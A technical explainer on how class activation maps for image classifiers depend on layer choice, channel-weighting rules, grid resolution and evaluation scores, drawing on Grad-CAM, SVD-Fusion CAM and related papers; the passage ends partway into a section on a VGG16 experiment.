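# How layer choice, training length and input size change class activation maps

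## How a class activation map is made and where choices enter

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap showing which parts of an image, by one particular calculation, led a neural network to a given classification. If the network labels a photograph "tabby cat", the map for that class should be bright over the regions that raised the cat score. CAMs are one of several saliency methods, which score each part of an input by its importance to a model's output. Researchers use CAMs to check what a classifier relies on, find bias in training data, and locate objects when the training images have class labels but no outlines.

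Whoever makes a class activation map chooses a layer of the network, a rule for weighting that layer's activations, and several display settings. Whoever trained the network has already chosen how long to train it and what size of image to train it on. Different choices can produce visibly different heatmaps for the same image and class.

### From pixels to class scores

CAMs come from convolutional neural networks, the standard design for image classification through most of the 2010s. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the grid of numbers that represents the image. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map or channel, with high values wherever the image contains the pattern that the filter matches. A layer has many filters, and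 each produces its own feature map. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a textbook, gives the example that one might detect edges and another corners. Filters in later layers take all the previous layer's feature maps as input and come to detect larger patterns, such as parts of objects.

The grids shrink as the image passes through the network. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) defines stride as the distance between two consecutive positions of the kernel, so a filter that moves two steps at a time halves the width of the grid. These reductions multiply, and in discussions of heatmaps a layer's stride usually means the total factor by which its grid is coarser than the input. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) examined layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, where an input 224 pixels across produces grids 56, 14 and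 7 cells across, corresponding to strides of 4, 16 and 32. One cell of the 7 by 7 grid covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, though pixels well beyond that block also influence its value.

The network then turns its last feature maps into one score per class. Older designs feed every value into fully connected layers, which give each value its own weight and discard the grid layout. *Network In Network* (2013) instead proposed global average pooling (GAP), which replaces each feature map with its mean. Many later networks follow GAP with a single linear classifier that has one weight for each pair of channel and class. For each class, the classifier multiplies each channel's mean by its weight and adds the products to get the logit, the raw score for that class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

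Training sets all these weights. The network processes labelled images in small batches, a loss function measures how wrong the outputs are, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Training usually runs for many epochs, and engineers save the weights at intervals as checkpoints. Two checkpoints from one training run share an architecture but have different weights, so they should be treated as different networks when explaining their outputs.

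### The formulas for original CAM and Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the original CAM for networks that end in GAP and one linear classifier. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ for the classifier's weight from channel $k$ to class $c$. The logit is

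$$S_c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The second form only swaps the order of the two sums, but it exposes a quantity for each cell, and that quantity is the heatmap:

$$M_c(i,j)=\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The mean of the map equals the logit when the classifier has no constant term. Zhou and colleagues set that term to zero, having found that it hardly affected classification. Original CAM therefore shows exactly how much each cell of the last layer adds to the logit, but the formula does not divide a cell's contribution among the pixels that influenced it.

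The price is the restriction on architecture. A network with fully connected layers at the end has no weights $w^c_k$ to read off, so its owner must rebuild and retrain it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed that requirement by taking the weights from gradients. The gradient $\partial S_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the logit changes when the value in one cell of one feature map changes slightly. Grad-CAM averages it over the cells of each channel, uses the average as the channel's weight, and adds up the weighted feature maps:

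$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative values with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because they wanted only evidence for a class, and assumed that negative cells belonged mostly to other objects in the picture. The method works at any convolutional layer of a trained network. Some later methods skip the averaging and multiply each cell by its own gradient.

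### Why the two agree just before the pooling

Suppose the explained layer, the one whose feature maps go into the heatmap, feeds GAP directly and one linear classifier follows. The value $A^k_{ij}$ then enters the logit in a single place, inside the mean of channel $k$, where its coefficient is $w^c_k/Z$. Hence

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w^c_k}{Z}\quad\text{for every cell }(i,j).$$

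The gradient is the same at every cell in a channel, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Therefore $\alpha^c_k=w^c_k/Z$, and the Grad-CAM map is the original CAM divided by $Z$ with its negative cells set to zero. The division has no visible effect once the map is on a common scale. Selvaraju and colleagues prove the equivalence in their appendix. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) and *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) point out that cell-by-cell gradient weighting gives the same result at this layer, because the gradient is constant within each channel.

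A network with four cells and two channels is small enough to check by hand. Channel 1 has the value 4 in the top-left cell, channel 2 has the value 2 in the bottom-right cell, and all other values are 0. The classifier weights for the class are 2 for channel 1 and 4 for channel 2.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Active cell | top left | bottom right |
| Value in that cell | 4 | 2 |
| Mean over the four cells | 1 | 0.5 |
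| Classifier weight | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution to the logit | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient at every cell | 0.5 | 1 |
| Original CAM at the active cell | 8 | 8 |
| Grad-CAM at the active cell | 2 | 2 |

The logit is 2 + 2 = 4, which is also the mean of the original CAM, (8 + 0 + 0 + 8)/4. The Grad-CAM map is 2 at both active cells. Each of its values is a quarter of the original CAM's, so the two maps are identical when rescaled to a maximum of 1. The two active cells have equal values because channel 1's stronger activation offsets channel 2's larger weight.

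The agreement is not guaranteed if an activation function such as ReLU sits between the explained layer and the pooling, because the gradient is then zero wherever the layer's value is negative and no longer constant over the channel. This problem is easy to miss because "the last convolutional layer" can mean the values before or after the activation function. The derivation holds only for the values after it.

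The map also depends on which score is differentiated. Selvaraju and colleagues use the logit, while Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use the softmax probability $p_c$ for brain scans. At the layer just before GAP, the gradient of $p_c$ is still the same at every position in a channel, but its value becomes $\frac{p_c}{Z}\big(w^c_k-\sum_j p_j w^j_k\big)$, where $j$ runs over all the classes. A channel with the same weight for every class therefore gets zero weight in the map, whereas original CAM gives it the full $w^c_k$.

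### From network to picture

In practice the formula is one step in a longer procedure, and most of the steps involve a decision.

1. An engineer trains the network for some number of epochs, on images of some size, and keeps one checkpoint.
2. The person making the map resizes the image to the network's input size, often 224 by 224 pixels, and runs the network. This fills in every layer's feature maps and produces the logits.
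3. They pick a class and a score for it (logit or probability). The class may be the network's top prediction or the correct label, and on a misclassified image those are different maps.
4. They pick the layer to explain, in most published work the last convolutional one.
5. They compute a weight for each channel, add up the weighted feature maps and, in Grad-CAM, apply ReLU.
6. They normalise the result, commonly by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range, so that it runs from 0 to 1.
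7. They upsample the small grid to the size of the image and lay it over the picture in colour. The smooth contours of a published heatmap come from this interpolation. The network supplied perhaps 49 numbers.
8. If they need a box or an outline, they keep only the values above a threshold (20% of the maximum for Zhou and colleagues, 15% for Selvaraju and colleagues) and usually draw the box around the largest connected region.

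Normalising also removes the map's absolute scale. Classes with logits of 20 and 0.2 can both produce maps that peak at full red, so colours can be compared within one map but not between maps.

### Three scores for localisation

To compare maps numerically, researchers usually measure how well each map matches an object that a person has outlined. Suppose the object in the four-cell example fills only the top-left cell.

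**Intersection over union (IoU)** is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, and it ranges from 0 to 1. A heatmap has no definite edge, so it must be thresholded first. Thresholding the example at half its maximum keeps both active cells. The object occupies one of them, so the shared area is one cell, the total area is two, and the IoU is 0.5.

IoU is lower when a region is too large, even if the region contains the whole object. On one set of chest X-rays, *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) found that boxes from class activation mapping had 3.56 times the area of the target. If a box of that size fully contains its target, its IoU is 1/3.56, or 0.28.

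Many papers report the share of images that meet a set criterion rather than IoU itself. *Region-CAM* (2025) describes the usual top-1 localisation score, which counts an image as correct if the network's top prediction is correct and the box has an IoU of at least 0.5. Localisation error is the share of images that fail. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) criticises this scoring because an IoU of 50.1% counts the same as one of 99.99%, while 49.9% counts as a failure, just as 1% does.

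**The pointing game** counts a hit if the brightest point of the map lies on the object and a miss otherwise. The score is hits divided by hits plus misses. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, which introduced the test, allowed a 15-pixel margin around each object to avoid penalising coarse 7-cell CAMs. The score needs a baseline because photographers tend to put things in the middle. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5%, while CAM on GoogLeNet scored 80.8%. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, the centre rule scored 27.7% and CAM 41.6%. In the four-cell example, the two active cells tie for the maximum, so whether the result is a hit or a miss depends on how the software breaks ties.

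**Lift** is the share of the heatmap's total mass that falls inside the object, divided by the object's share of the image area. It uses the whole map and needs no threshold. *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced the undivided share as an energy-based version of the pointing game and reported that more than 60% of its maps' energy fell inside the object's box. However, a uniform map would also reach 60% on an object that fills 60% of the image. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the object's area share, which gives a uniform map a lift of 1. In the example, half the mass falls in a quarter of the image, so the lift is 2.

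Lift is only partly comparable across datasets with very different object sizes, although Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues regard it as comparable. A map with no information about the object scores 1 whatever the object's size, but the maximum possible lift falls as the object grows, from 50 for an object that fills 2% of the picture to 2 for one that fills half.

All three scores measure how well a map agrees with a human annotation of where the object is, not with the evidence the network used. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map of its evidence will be bright on the water and score badly. Faithfulness scores address this by comparing a map with changes in the model's output.

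### Changing the network and changing the reading

The number of epochs and the training resolution change the network's weights. The layer, channel weighting, normalisation, colour scale and threshold affect only how the map is computed from the trained network and displayed.

In the four-cell example, suppose further training lowers the second classifier weight from 4 to 2 and changes nothing else. The logit falls from 4 to 3, and the Grad-CAM map becomes 2 at top left and 1 at bottom right, or 1 and 0.5 after normalising. The bottom-right cell now contributes less to the logit than before. If we instead keep the original network and give both feature maps equal weight when building the heatmap, the sums are 4 and 2, which also normalise to 1 and 0.5. The heatmap is the same as after retraining, but the logit is still 4 and each active cell still contributes half of it. We can't tell from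 the heatmap alone which change occurred, but we can tell from the logits, because changing how the heatmap is built doesn't change the network's outputs.

Changing how a map is computed from a classifier can still have a large effect. When Selvaraju and colleagues left the final ReLU out of Grad-CAM but kept the same classifier, top-1 localisation error on the ImageNet validation images rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

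Another experiment in the same paper shows a change in the evidence a model uses. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using search-engine images in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The Grad-CAM maps were bright over faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set and retrained, the maps shifted to white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. The heatmaps alone would be weak proof that the model now relied on something else, but accuracy on a more balanced test set also rose from 82% to 90%, which a change of colour scale or layer cannot cause. This experiment changed the training data rather than the number of epochs or the resolution, but those also affect the maps by changing the weights.

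Feeding a trained network a larger copy of the same image falls between the two kinds of choice. It leaves the weights unchanged but changes the feature maps and the logits, and it may also change the evidence.

Changing a network to alter its maps often changes its classifications too, which makes the results hard to attribute. To get finer maps from GoogLeNet, Zhou and colleagues removed its last layers, which enlarged the grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, then added a new convolutional layer and trained the network further. Top-1 localisation error fell from 60.09% to 56.40%, while top-1 classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. They plausibly credit the better localisation to the finer grid, but the finer map comes from a different and slightly less accurate classifier, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the grid from that of the new weights.

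## Choosing the layer to explain

Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer, so someone who wants a finer heatmap can apply it to an earlier layer instead of rebuilding the network as Zhou and colleagues did. But users typically apply it only to the last layer, according to *Combi-CAM* (2026), a paper on networks that predict where a photograph was taken.

### Class information against grid resolution

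In a photograph of a cat on a striped sofa, an early channel that detects vertical edges is active on both the whiskers and the stripes. Grad-CAM gives the channel a single weight for the whole image, so if vertical edges raise the cat score on average, the map highlights the stripes too. A late channel draws on a much larger part of the image through many layers of filters. It may respond to little besides cat faces, in which case using a single weight does little harm.

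The grid gets coarser in deeper layers. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, note that early layers capture edges and textures in finer detail, but their maps are noisier and less specific to a class. They say this is why most CAM methods use the last convolutional layer. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) accepts the lower resolution for much the same reason.

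The last layer also has a mathematical advantage. When the explained layer feeds GAP directly, the weighted feature maps account for the whole logit. At earlier layers, the averaged gradients describe only how the logit responds to small changes, and the map's total may not equal the logit.

In *CAManim*, Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2024) made maps from every layer of several networks and joined them into videos. For a photograph of a bear, the early maps showed general patterns and edges, and the later ones focused on the bear. The team also scored each map's faithfulness with a method called ROAD, which blurs the pixels the map ranks highest and, separately, those it ranks lowest, then compares the effects on the class score. On the 152-layer network ResNet-152, the ROAD score started at about 0.4, fell in the middle layers and peaked at 0.473 near the end. The team attributes the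 high start to early maps that scatter over many small regions. Blurring those regions makes the whole bear hard to recognise, so the high early score doesn't show that the early maps are good explanations.

In all 12 combinations of network, image and method, the best layer scored higher than the final one, by between 0.011 and 0.499. This is weaker evidence against the convention of using the final layer than it appears, because the best of several hundred layers cannot score below the final one, and the 12 combinations used only two photographs. On ResNet-152, the final layer always scored within 0.0002 of zero, the score a blank map would get. Kaczmarek and colleagues warn that pooling and fully connected layers produce meaningless maps, and the "final layer" may have been one of those. They also caution that choosing a layer by how well its map seems to fit invites confirmation bias.

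### Counting the cells a target fills

A rule for choosing layers should therefore not depend on looking at the maps first. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues proposed one alongside their method, SVD-Fusion CAM. If a target fills a fraction $r$ of the image and a layer's grid has $H$ by $W$ cells, the target occupies about

$$n=r\,H\,W$$

cells. A map has one value per cell, so it can't show anything finer. The rule is to include a layer with a finer grid when $n$ falls below about four at the deepest layer. Whoever makes the map needs only the grid size and a rough idea of how large the targets are.

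| Grid | Cells | Share of the image that fills four cells | Cells filled by a target covering 1.41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 8.2% | 0.69 |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 6.3% | 0.90 |
| 14 × 14 | 196 | 2.0% | 2.8 |
| 30 × 30 | 900 | 0.44% | 12.7 |
| 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 0.13% | 44 |

A larger input image also adds cells, but it changes the feature maps as well.

The threshold of four comes from the pointing game. After bilinear upsampling, the usual form of interpolation, the brightest point of a map lies at the centre of a cell, so a hit is possible only if the target covers that centre. A target narrower than one cell can lie between two centres, and then no choice of channel weights will put the peak inside it. A target two cells wide and two cells high, with an area of four cells, always covers some cell centres.

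This argument gives only a rough threshold. A square target one cell wide covers a cell centre wherever it lies, so the strict minimum for a square is one cell. Four cells add a margin, because the peak can then land on any of several cells and still count as a hit. The rule also ignores shape, because a target eight cells long and half a cell wide has an area of four cells but can miss every centre. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues call it a geometric argument rather than a theorem, and they treat the cell count as a limit on how precise a map can be, though a given map may be much less precise.

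### Results on brain scans and photographs

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested the rule on two datasets with very different target sizes. PASCAL VOC 2012 consists of everyday photographs with boxes around objects from 20 categories. BRISC 2025 consists of brain MRI slices with pixel-level tumour outlines. On average, the objects filled 44.4% of the photograph and the tumours 3.29% of the scan. The classifiers were EfficientNet-B0 for the photographs and EfficientNet-B1, a larger convolutional network from the same family, for the scans. The scan classifier labelled 97.90% of 1,000 test slices correctly, so a poor classifier can't explain poor maps of the scans. They chose their settings on 596 photographs and 744 slices, then reported results on a different set of 1,401 photographs and 859 slices.

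SVD-Fusion CAM has a single-layer version and a fused version. The single-layer version uses the deepest convolutional layer, which has 8 by 8 cells for the scans and 7 by 7 for the photographs. The fused version averages the map from that layer with one from a finer layer, which has 30 by 30 cells for the scans and 28 by 28 for the photographs. Both versions weight the feature maps by the same rule, so comparing them shows the effect of adding the finer layer.

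| | Glioma | Meningioma | Pituitary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 254 | 305 | 300 |
| Mean share of the image | 3.86% | 4.66% | 1.41% |
| Cells on the 8 × 8 grid | 2.47 | 2.98 | 0.90 |
| Cells on the 30 × 30 grid | 34.7 | 41.9 | 12.7 |
| Pointing game, Grad-CAM | 9.4% | 46.9% | 1.3% |
| Pointing game, SVD-Fusion CAM, single layer | 14.6% | 53.4% | 7.3% |
| Pointing game, SVD-Fusion CAM, fused | 23.6% | 75.1% | 27.7% |
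| Median lift, SVD-Fusion CAM, fused | 1.73 | 4.20 | 1.70 |

Pituitary tumours show the effect of grid size most clearly. The average one covers 1.41% of the image, which is 0.90 cells on the 8 by 8 grid and 12.7 cells on the 30 by 30 grid. Every method did badly on the coarse grid. LayerCAM, the best of the eight existing methods compared, put its peak inside the tumour in 12.3% of slices. Adding the finer layer raised SVD-Fusion CAM's rate from 7.3% to 27.7%.

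The coarse grid failed far more often than its geometry predicts, although Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues regard the failure as predicted by the cell count. A round target with an area of 0.90 cells, placed at random on a grid, covers a cell centre about 85% of the time. Some tumours are smaller than average, which lowers that figure, but hardly to 7.3%, let alone Grad-CAM's 1.3%. In most of the misses, then, the peak was probably in the wrong cell. The finer layer helped, but the gap between cell centres can't be the main reason it was needed.

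The results by tumour type also follow the rule only loosely. Fusion gave pituitary tumours the largest relative improvement (3.8-fold), but the gain in percentage points was slightly larger for meningiomas (21.7 against 20.4), which fill three times as many cells. The paper describes gliomas and meningiomas as already having adequate coverage, yet both fall below its own threshold of four.

Gliomas and meningiomas fill similar numbers of cells, 2.47 and 2.98, but their median lifts are 1.73 and 4.20. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses different evidence for each. Meningiomas have sharp margins and a fairly uniform appearance, so most of the useful evidence lies inside the outline. Gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue, which swells and shifts, and a classifier may use those changes too. An accurate map would then be bright outside the outline, which would lower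 its lift. This explanation is medically plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to hide the surrounding tissue and check whether the glioma score drops.

Results on chest X-rays are another reason to treat the cell count only as a limit. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared five explanation methods on images of collapsed lungs, where the annotated region averaged 1.4% of the image. For a region of n pixels, the score was the share of the n highest-ranked pixels that fell inside it. A random ranking would score about 0.014. Grad-CAM scored 0.009 to 0.024, but methods that score individual pixels, and so have no coarse grid, reached only 0.014 to 0.033. A finer grid helps little if the classifier relies on something outside the annotated region, which Cedro and Chlebus consider likely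 here.

The photographs cover a wider range of object sizes. Fusion raised the pointing-game score by 21.4 percentage points for objects below 5% of the image (under 2.5 cells on the 7 by 7 grid), but by only 1.0 point for objects above 35% (over 17 cells). Across individual photographs, the gain tended to be smaller for larger objects, though the correlation was weak (−0.158). As a check, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used the trend in the photographs to predict the gain for tumours of average size. They predicted 17.4 points and measured 17.5, but they warn against reading much into such a close match.

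They also looked for the object size at which fusion starts to do harm. Fusion lowered the IoU and the share of the map's mass inside the object over all the photographs, but raised both when they kept only objects below 10% of the image. The effect changed sign at an average object size between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, which they take as support for the threshold of four. The agreement is partly luck, because the argument for four cells concerns where the peak falls, and the pointing game, the only score that measures this, improved with fusion at every size. The finding is still useful in practice, because it shows that for large objects, adding a finer layer improves the placement of the peak only a little and makes the rest of the map less compact.

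### "The last layer" in DenseNet-201

The advice to read the last layer is also ambiguous when people disagree about which layer that is. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) ran into this problem with DenseNet-201, a 201-layer convolutional network, while testing whether heatmaps depend on the class they are supposed to explain. For each image, they made one map for the network's top prediction and another for its second-highest prediction, then measured the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%.

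Williamson and colleagues tested six methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, LayerCAM and their own, CASE. All six passed at DenseNet-201's last convolution. Grad-CAM failed every time on three other networks, so DenseNet appeared to be unusually good at telling classes apart. It still did when they retrained it from five different random starting points. They then tried norm5, a normalisation layer slightly later in the network, just before the pooling. With the same images, network and test, only CASE and Score-CAM passed there.

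Williamson and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. They found fewer than 20 active channels per class at the convolution and about 1,050 at norm5, and concluded that the convolution keeps a small, selective set of features. But the convolution has only 32 channels, while norm5 has 1,920. Twenty out of 32 is a larger share than 1,050 out of 1,920, so these counts alone don't show that the convolution is sparser.

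DenseNet's design suggests another explanation. Each convolution in its final block adds 32 channels to a stack, and the classifier uses all 1,920 channels in the finished stack. A map from the last convolution therefore covers only 32 channels, fewer than 2% of the total. It may differ sharply between two classes while showing only a small part of what produced either score. Two random maps would also pass the test, so passing it shows little. Norm5 includes all 1,920 channels, and its maps may be similar because the network's top two classes depend on the same part of the image, as they might with two breeds of dog.

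Neither layer is correct for every purpose. *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025) uses the whole final block as the explained layer in its code for the smaller DenseNet-121, but for ResNet-50 it averages maps from the second-to-last and third-to-last groups of layers. Because "the last layer" is ambiguous, a report should give the exact name of the layer in the code.

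### Errors in picking a layer

Averaging the maps from the last few layers often adds no finer detail, because most convolutional networks shrink the grid at only a few points and the layers in between share one size. For example, the last five layers may all have 7 by 7 cells. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues instead list the distinct grid sizes and consider only the deepest layer at each.

Software that searches a network for convolutional layers can also return layers whose output has no spatial detail. EfficientNet contains squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which average each channel to a single number and use the results to scale the channels. Some layers inside these blocks are convolutions, but their output is 1 by 1, so upsampling it to the size of the image gives a map of a single colour. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues leave these layers out. Printing the shape of a layer's output before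 making the map will reveal the mistake.

Reading a layer before its activation function is a harder mistake to spot, because the map looks normal. Suppose a layer has two cells and two channels, followed by ReLU and GAP, and both classifier weights are 1.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel A before ReLU | 3 | −2 |
| Channel B before ReLU | −1 | 2 |
| Channel A after ReLU | 3 | 0 |
| Channel B after ReLU | 0 | 2 |
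| Grad-CAM read after ReLU, normalised | 1 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM read before ReLU, normalised | 1 | 0 |

The logit is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, and cell 2 supplies 40% of it. A map computed from the activations after ReLU shows this contribution. Before ReLU, both channels have the same averaged gradient, so the −2 and 2 in cell 2 cancel and the map is zero there, even though ReLU removes the −2 before it can affect the logit.

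The SVD-Fusion CAM study computes its maps from values taken before the activation function, which affects at least two of its results. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient, have median lifts of 1.65 and 2.02 on the scans. The two methods would have produced identical maps if the study had used the values that go directly into the pooling. XGrad-CAM, which divides by the sum of each channel's values, has a lift of 0.65, worse than a uniform map. Its formula assumes that no values are negative, and negative values can bring the sum close to zero. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report the score but do not count it against the method.

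### Vision transformers

Vision transformers need a different approach because they have no convolutional feature maps in the usual sense. A standard vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. The tokens pass through a series of blocks, each of which uses an operation called attention to mix information between them. Many of these networks add a class token, which belongs to no patch, and the classifier uses only the final version of that token. To make a heatmap, the software arranges the patch tokens back into a grid and treats each position in a token's list as a channel. With 16-pixel patches and a 224-pixel input, the grid is 14 by 14 at every depth, so an earlier block gives no finer map. Depth still matters because a patch's token contains more information from elsewhere in the image after each block.

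In a vision transformer that classifies from its class token, the patch tokens can no longer influence the class token after the last attention step, so the gradient of the class score with respect to those later patch tokens is zero. *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, from the documentation of the image-classification library MMPretrain, therefore tells users not to use the output of the last attention block. A common alternative is the normalisation layer at the start of that block, before attention.

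The mistake may have affected published scores. Cedro and Chlebus computed Grad-CAM maps for their two transformers at a layer named "layernorm_after" in the last block. In the widely used Hugging Face code, a layer of that name comes after attention. The transformers scored 0.195 and 0.203 on lung scans, where the annotated region averaged 18.1% of the image, and 0.313 and 0.315 on pet photographs, where it averaged 29.7%. Random rankings would have done nearly as well. All nine convolutional networks scored higher on the pet photographs, from 0.357 to 0.458, but that gap could come from the choice of layer rather than from the transformers.

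Avoiding the end of the network still leaves many options. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places within a block to take the values from and two ways to weight them, by the gradient at the class token or by the average gradient over the patches. The common model ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, which makes 144 possible maps for one image and one class. When they drew these maps for a photograph of a terrier, some were bright on the dog, some on its surroundings, and some looked almost like negatives of the others. Middle blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last one, but a single photograph is little evidence for which block to prefer. *LeGrad* (2024), which proposes an explanation method for transformers, tried Grad-CAM with and without the class token in the gradient calculation. Including it improved the scores slightly, and the paper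 considers both options valid.

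## Weighting the channels and combining layers

After choosing a layer, a user still needs a rule for weighting its feature maps. Grad-CAM weights each map by the mean gradient, and most later methods use a different weight. Several of these rules give the same result at a layer that feeds directly into global average pooling, but they can give very different results at earlier layers and in networks with fully connected layers after the last convolution.

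### One weight per channel

Write $g^k_{ij}=\partial S_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ for the gradient of the class score at one cell of channel $k$. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, replaced the plain mean with a weighted sum of the positive gradients, meant for images that contain several objects of one class:

$$w^c_k=\sum_{i,j}a^k_{ij}\,\max(0,g^k_{ij}),\qquad a^k_{ij}=\frac{(g^k_{ij})^2}{2(g^k_{ij})^2+(g^k_{ij})^3\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}.$$

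The squares and cubes stand in for second and third derivatives of the score, which would be expensive to compute.

Lerma and Lucas (2022) pointed out in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* that the coefficient simplifies to $1/(2+g^k_{ij}\sum A^k)$, and that the second term in the denominator is usually small. For one photograph in VGG16, a 2014 network that ends in fully connected layers, most coefficients lay between 0.48 and 0.53. The coefficients for another 10,000 photographs were also concentrated around one half. Normalising the map removes a nearly constant factor, so Grad-CAM++ is close to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero before averaging. The exceptions are numerical artefacts that occur when the denominator is close to zero, and over the 10,000 photographs they reached extremes of about −1.4 million and 560,000.

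Dropping the negative gradients therefore seems to matter more than using the higher derivatives. When Chattopadhay and colleagues included the negative gradients again, their method did worse than Grad-CAM on 2,510 photographs. Lerma and Lucas also found software that uses only positive gradients but labels the result "Grad-CAM", so the Grad-CAM scores in two papers may come from different formulas.

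Score-CAM avoids gradients. For each channel, the software upsamples the feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it and runs the network on the result. The channel's weight is the change in the class score:

$$w^c_k=f_c\big(X\odot u(A^k)\big)-f_c(X_b).$$

Here $f_c$ is the network's score for the class, $X$ the image, $u$ the upsampling and rescaling, $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel, and $X_b$ a baseline image. The baseline is another setting, and *Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) reports that researchers have used black, grey and blurred versions. Score-CAM measures the effect of removing most of the image, whereas a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Score-CAM needs one run of the network per channel. Cai reports that it takes more than 32 hours for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on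 ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM takes 30 minutes.

### One weight per cell

HiResCAM multiplies every value by its own gradient and adds up the products. LayerCAM does the same but keeps only the positive gradients:

$$L^{\text{HiRes}}_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}\Big),\qquad L^{\text{Layer}}_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\max(0,g^k_{ij})\,A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

For example, we can replace the pooling in the network with four cells and two channels with a fully connected layer that reads only the top-left cell, leaving the feature maps unchanged. The logit is now 2 times channel 1's value in that cell plus 4 times channel 2's value. The mean gradients are still 0.5 and 1, but all of the gradient is now in the top-left cell.

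| | Top left | Bottom right | Other two cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, value | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2, value | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Channel 1, gradient | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2, gradient | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| HiResCAM and LayerCAM | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The logit is 8, and all of it comes from the top-left cell, but Grad-CAM marks both active cells equally. Lowering channel 2's bottom-right value from 2 to 0 halves the total of Grad-CAM's map but leaves the logit and HiResCAM's map unchanged. Lowering channel 1's top-left value from 4 to 3 reduces both the logit and the total of HiResCAM's map from 8 to 6, while the total of Grad-CAM's map falls by only 0.5.

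More generally, small changes $\Delta A$ in the activations change the score by $\sum g\,\Delta A$ to first order, and HiResCAM's total changes by the same amount if its weights are held fixed. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that for any other weighting, the two changes differ by at most the distance between its weights and the true gradients, multiplied by the size of $\Delta A$. In the example, that distance is 0 for HiResCAM and $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, for Grad-CAM.

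A better choice of channel weight cannot always fix this. Suppose channel 1 also had the value 4 at bottom left. That value would not affect the score, but any rule that gives channel 1 a single positive weight would mark both of its active cells equally.

Following the gradients less closely can improve localisation. SVD-Fusion CAM uses singular value decomposition to split the gradients of all channels together into spatial patterns ordered by size, then keeps only the few largest. Even the five largest account for only 63–69% of the squared gradients, yet with one layer the method reached a median lift of 2.19 on the brain scans, above HiResCAM's 2.02. The discarded part of the gradients influenced the score to first order, but it apparently drew the map away from the tumours.

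### Heat where the network cannot look

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a real network with the same defect as the four-cell example. They took a version of VGG16 whose last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid and permanently zeroed the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of that grid to the rest of the network. They then trained it on ImageNet, where it reached 66.5% top-1 accuracy, compared with 71.5% without this change, so it was still a reasonable classifier.

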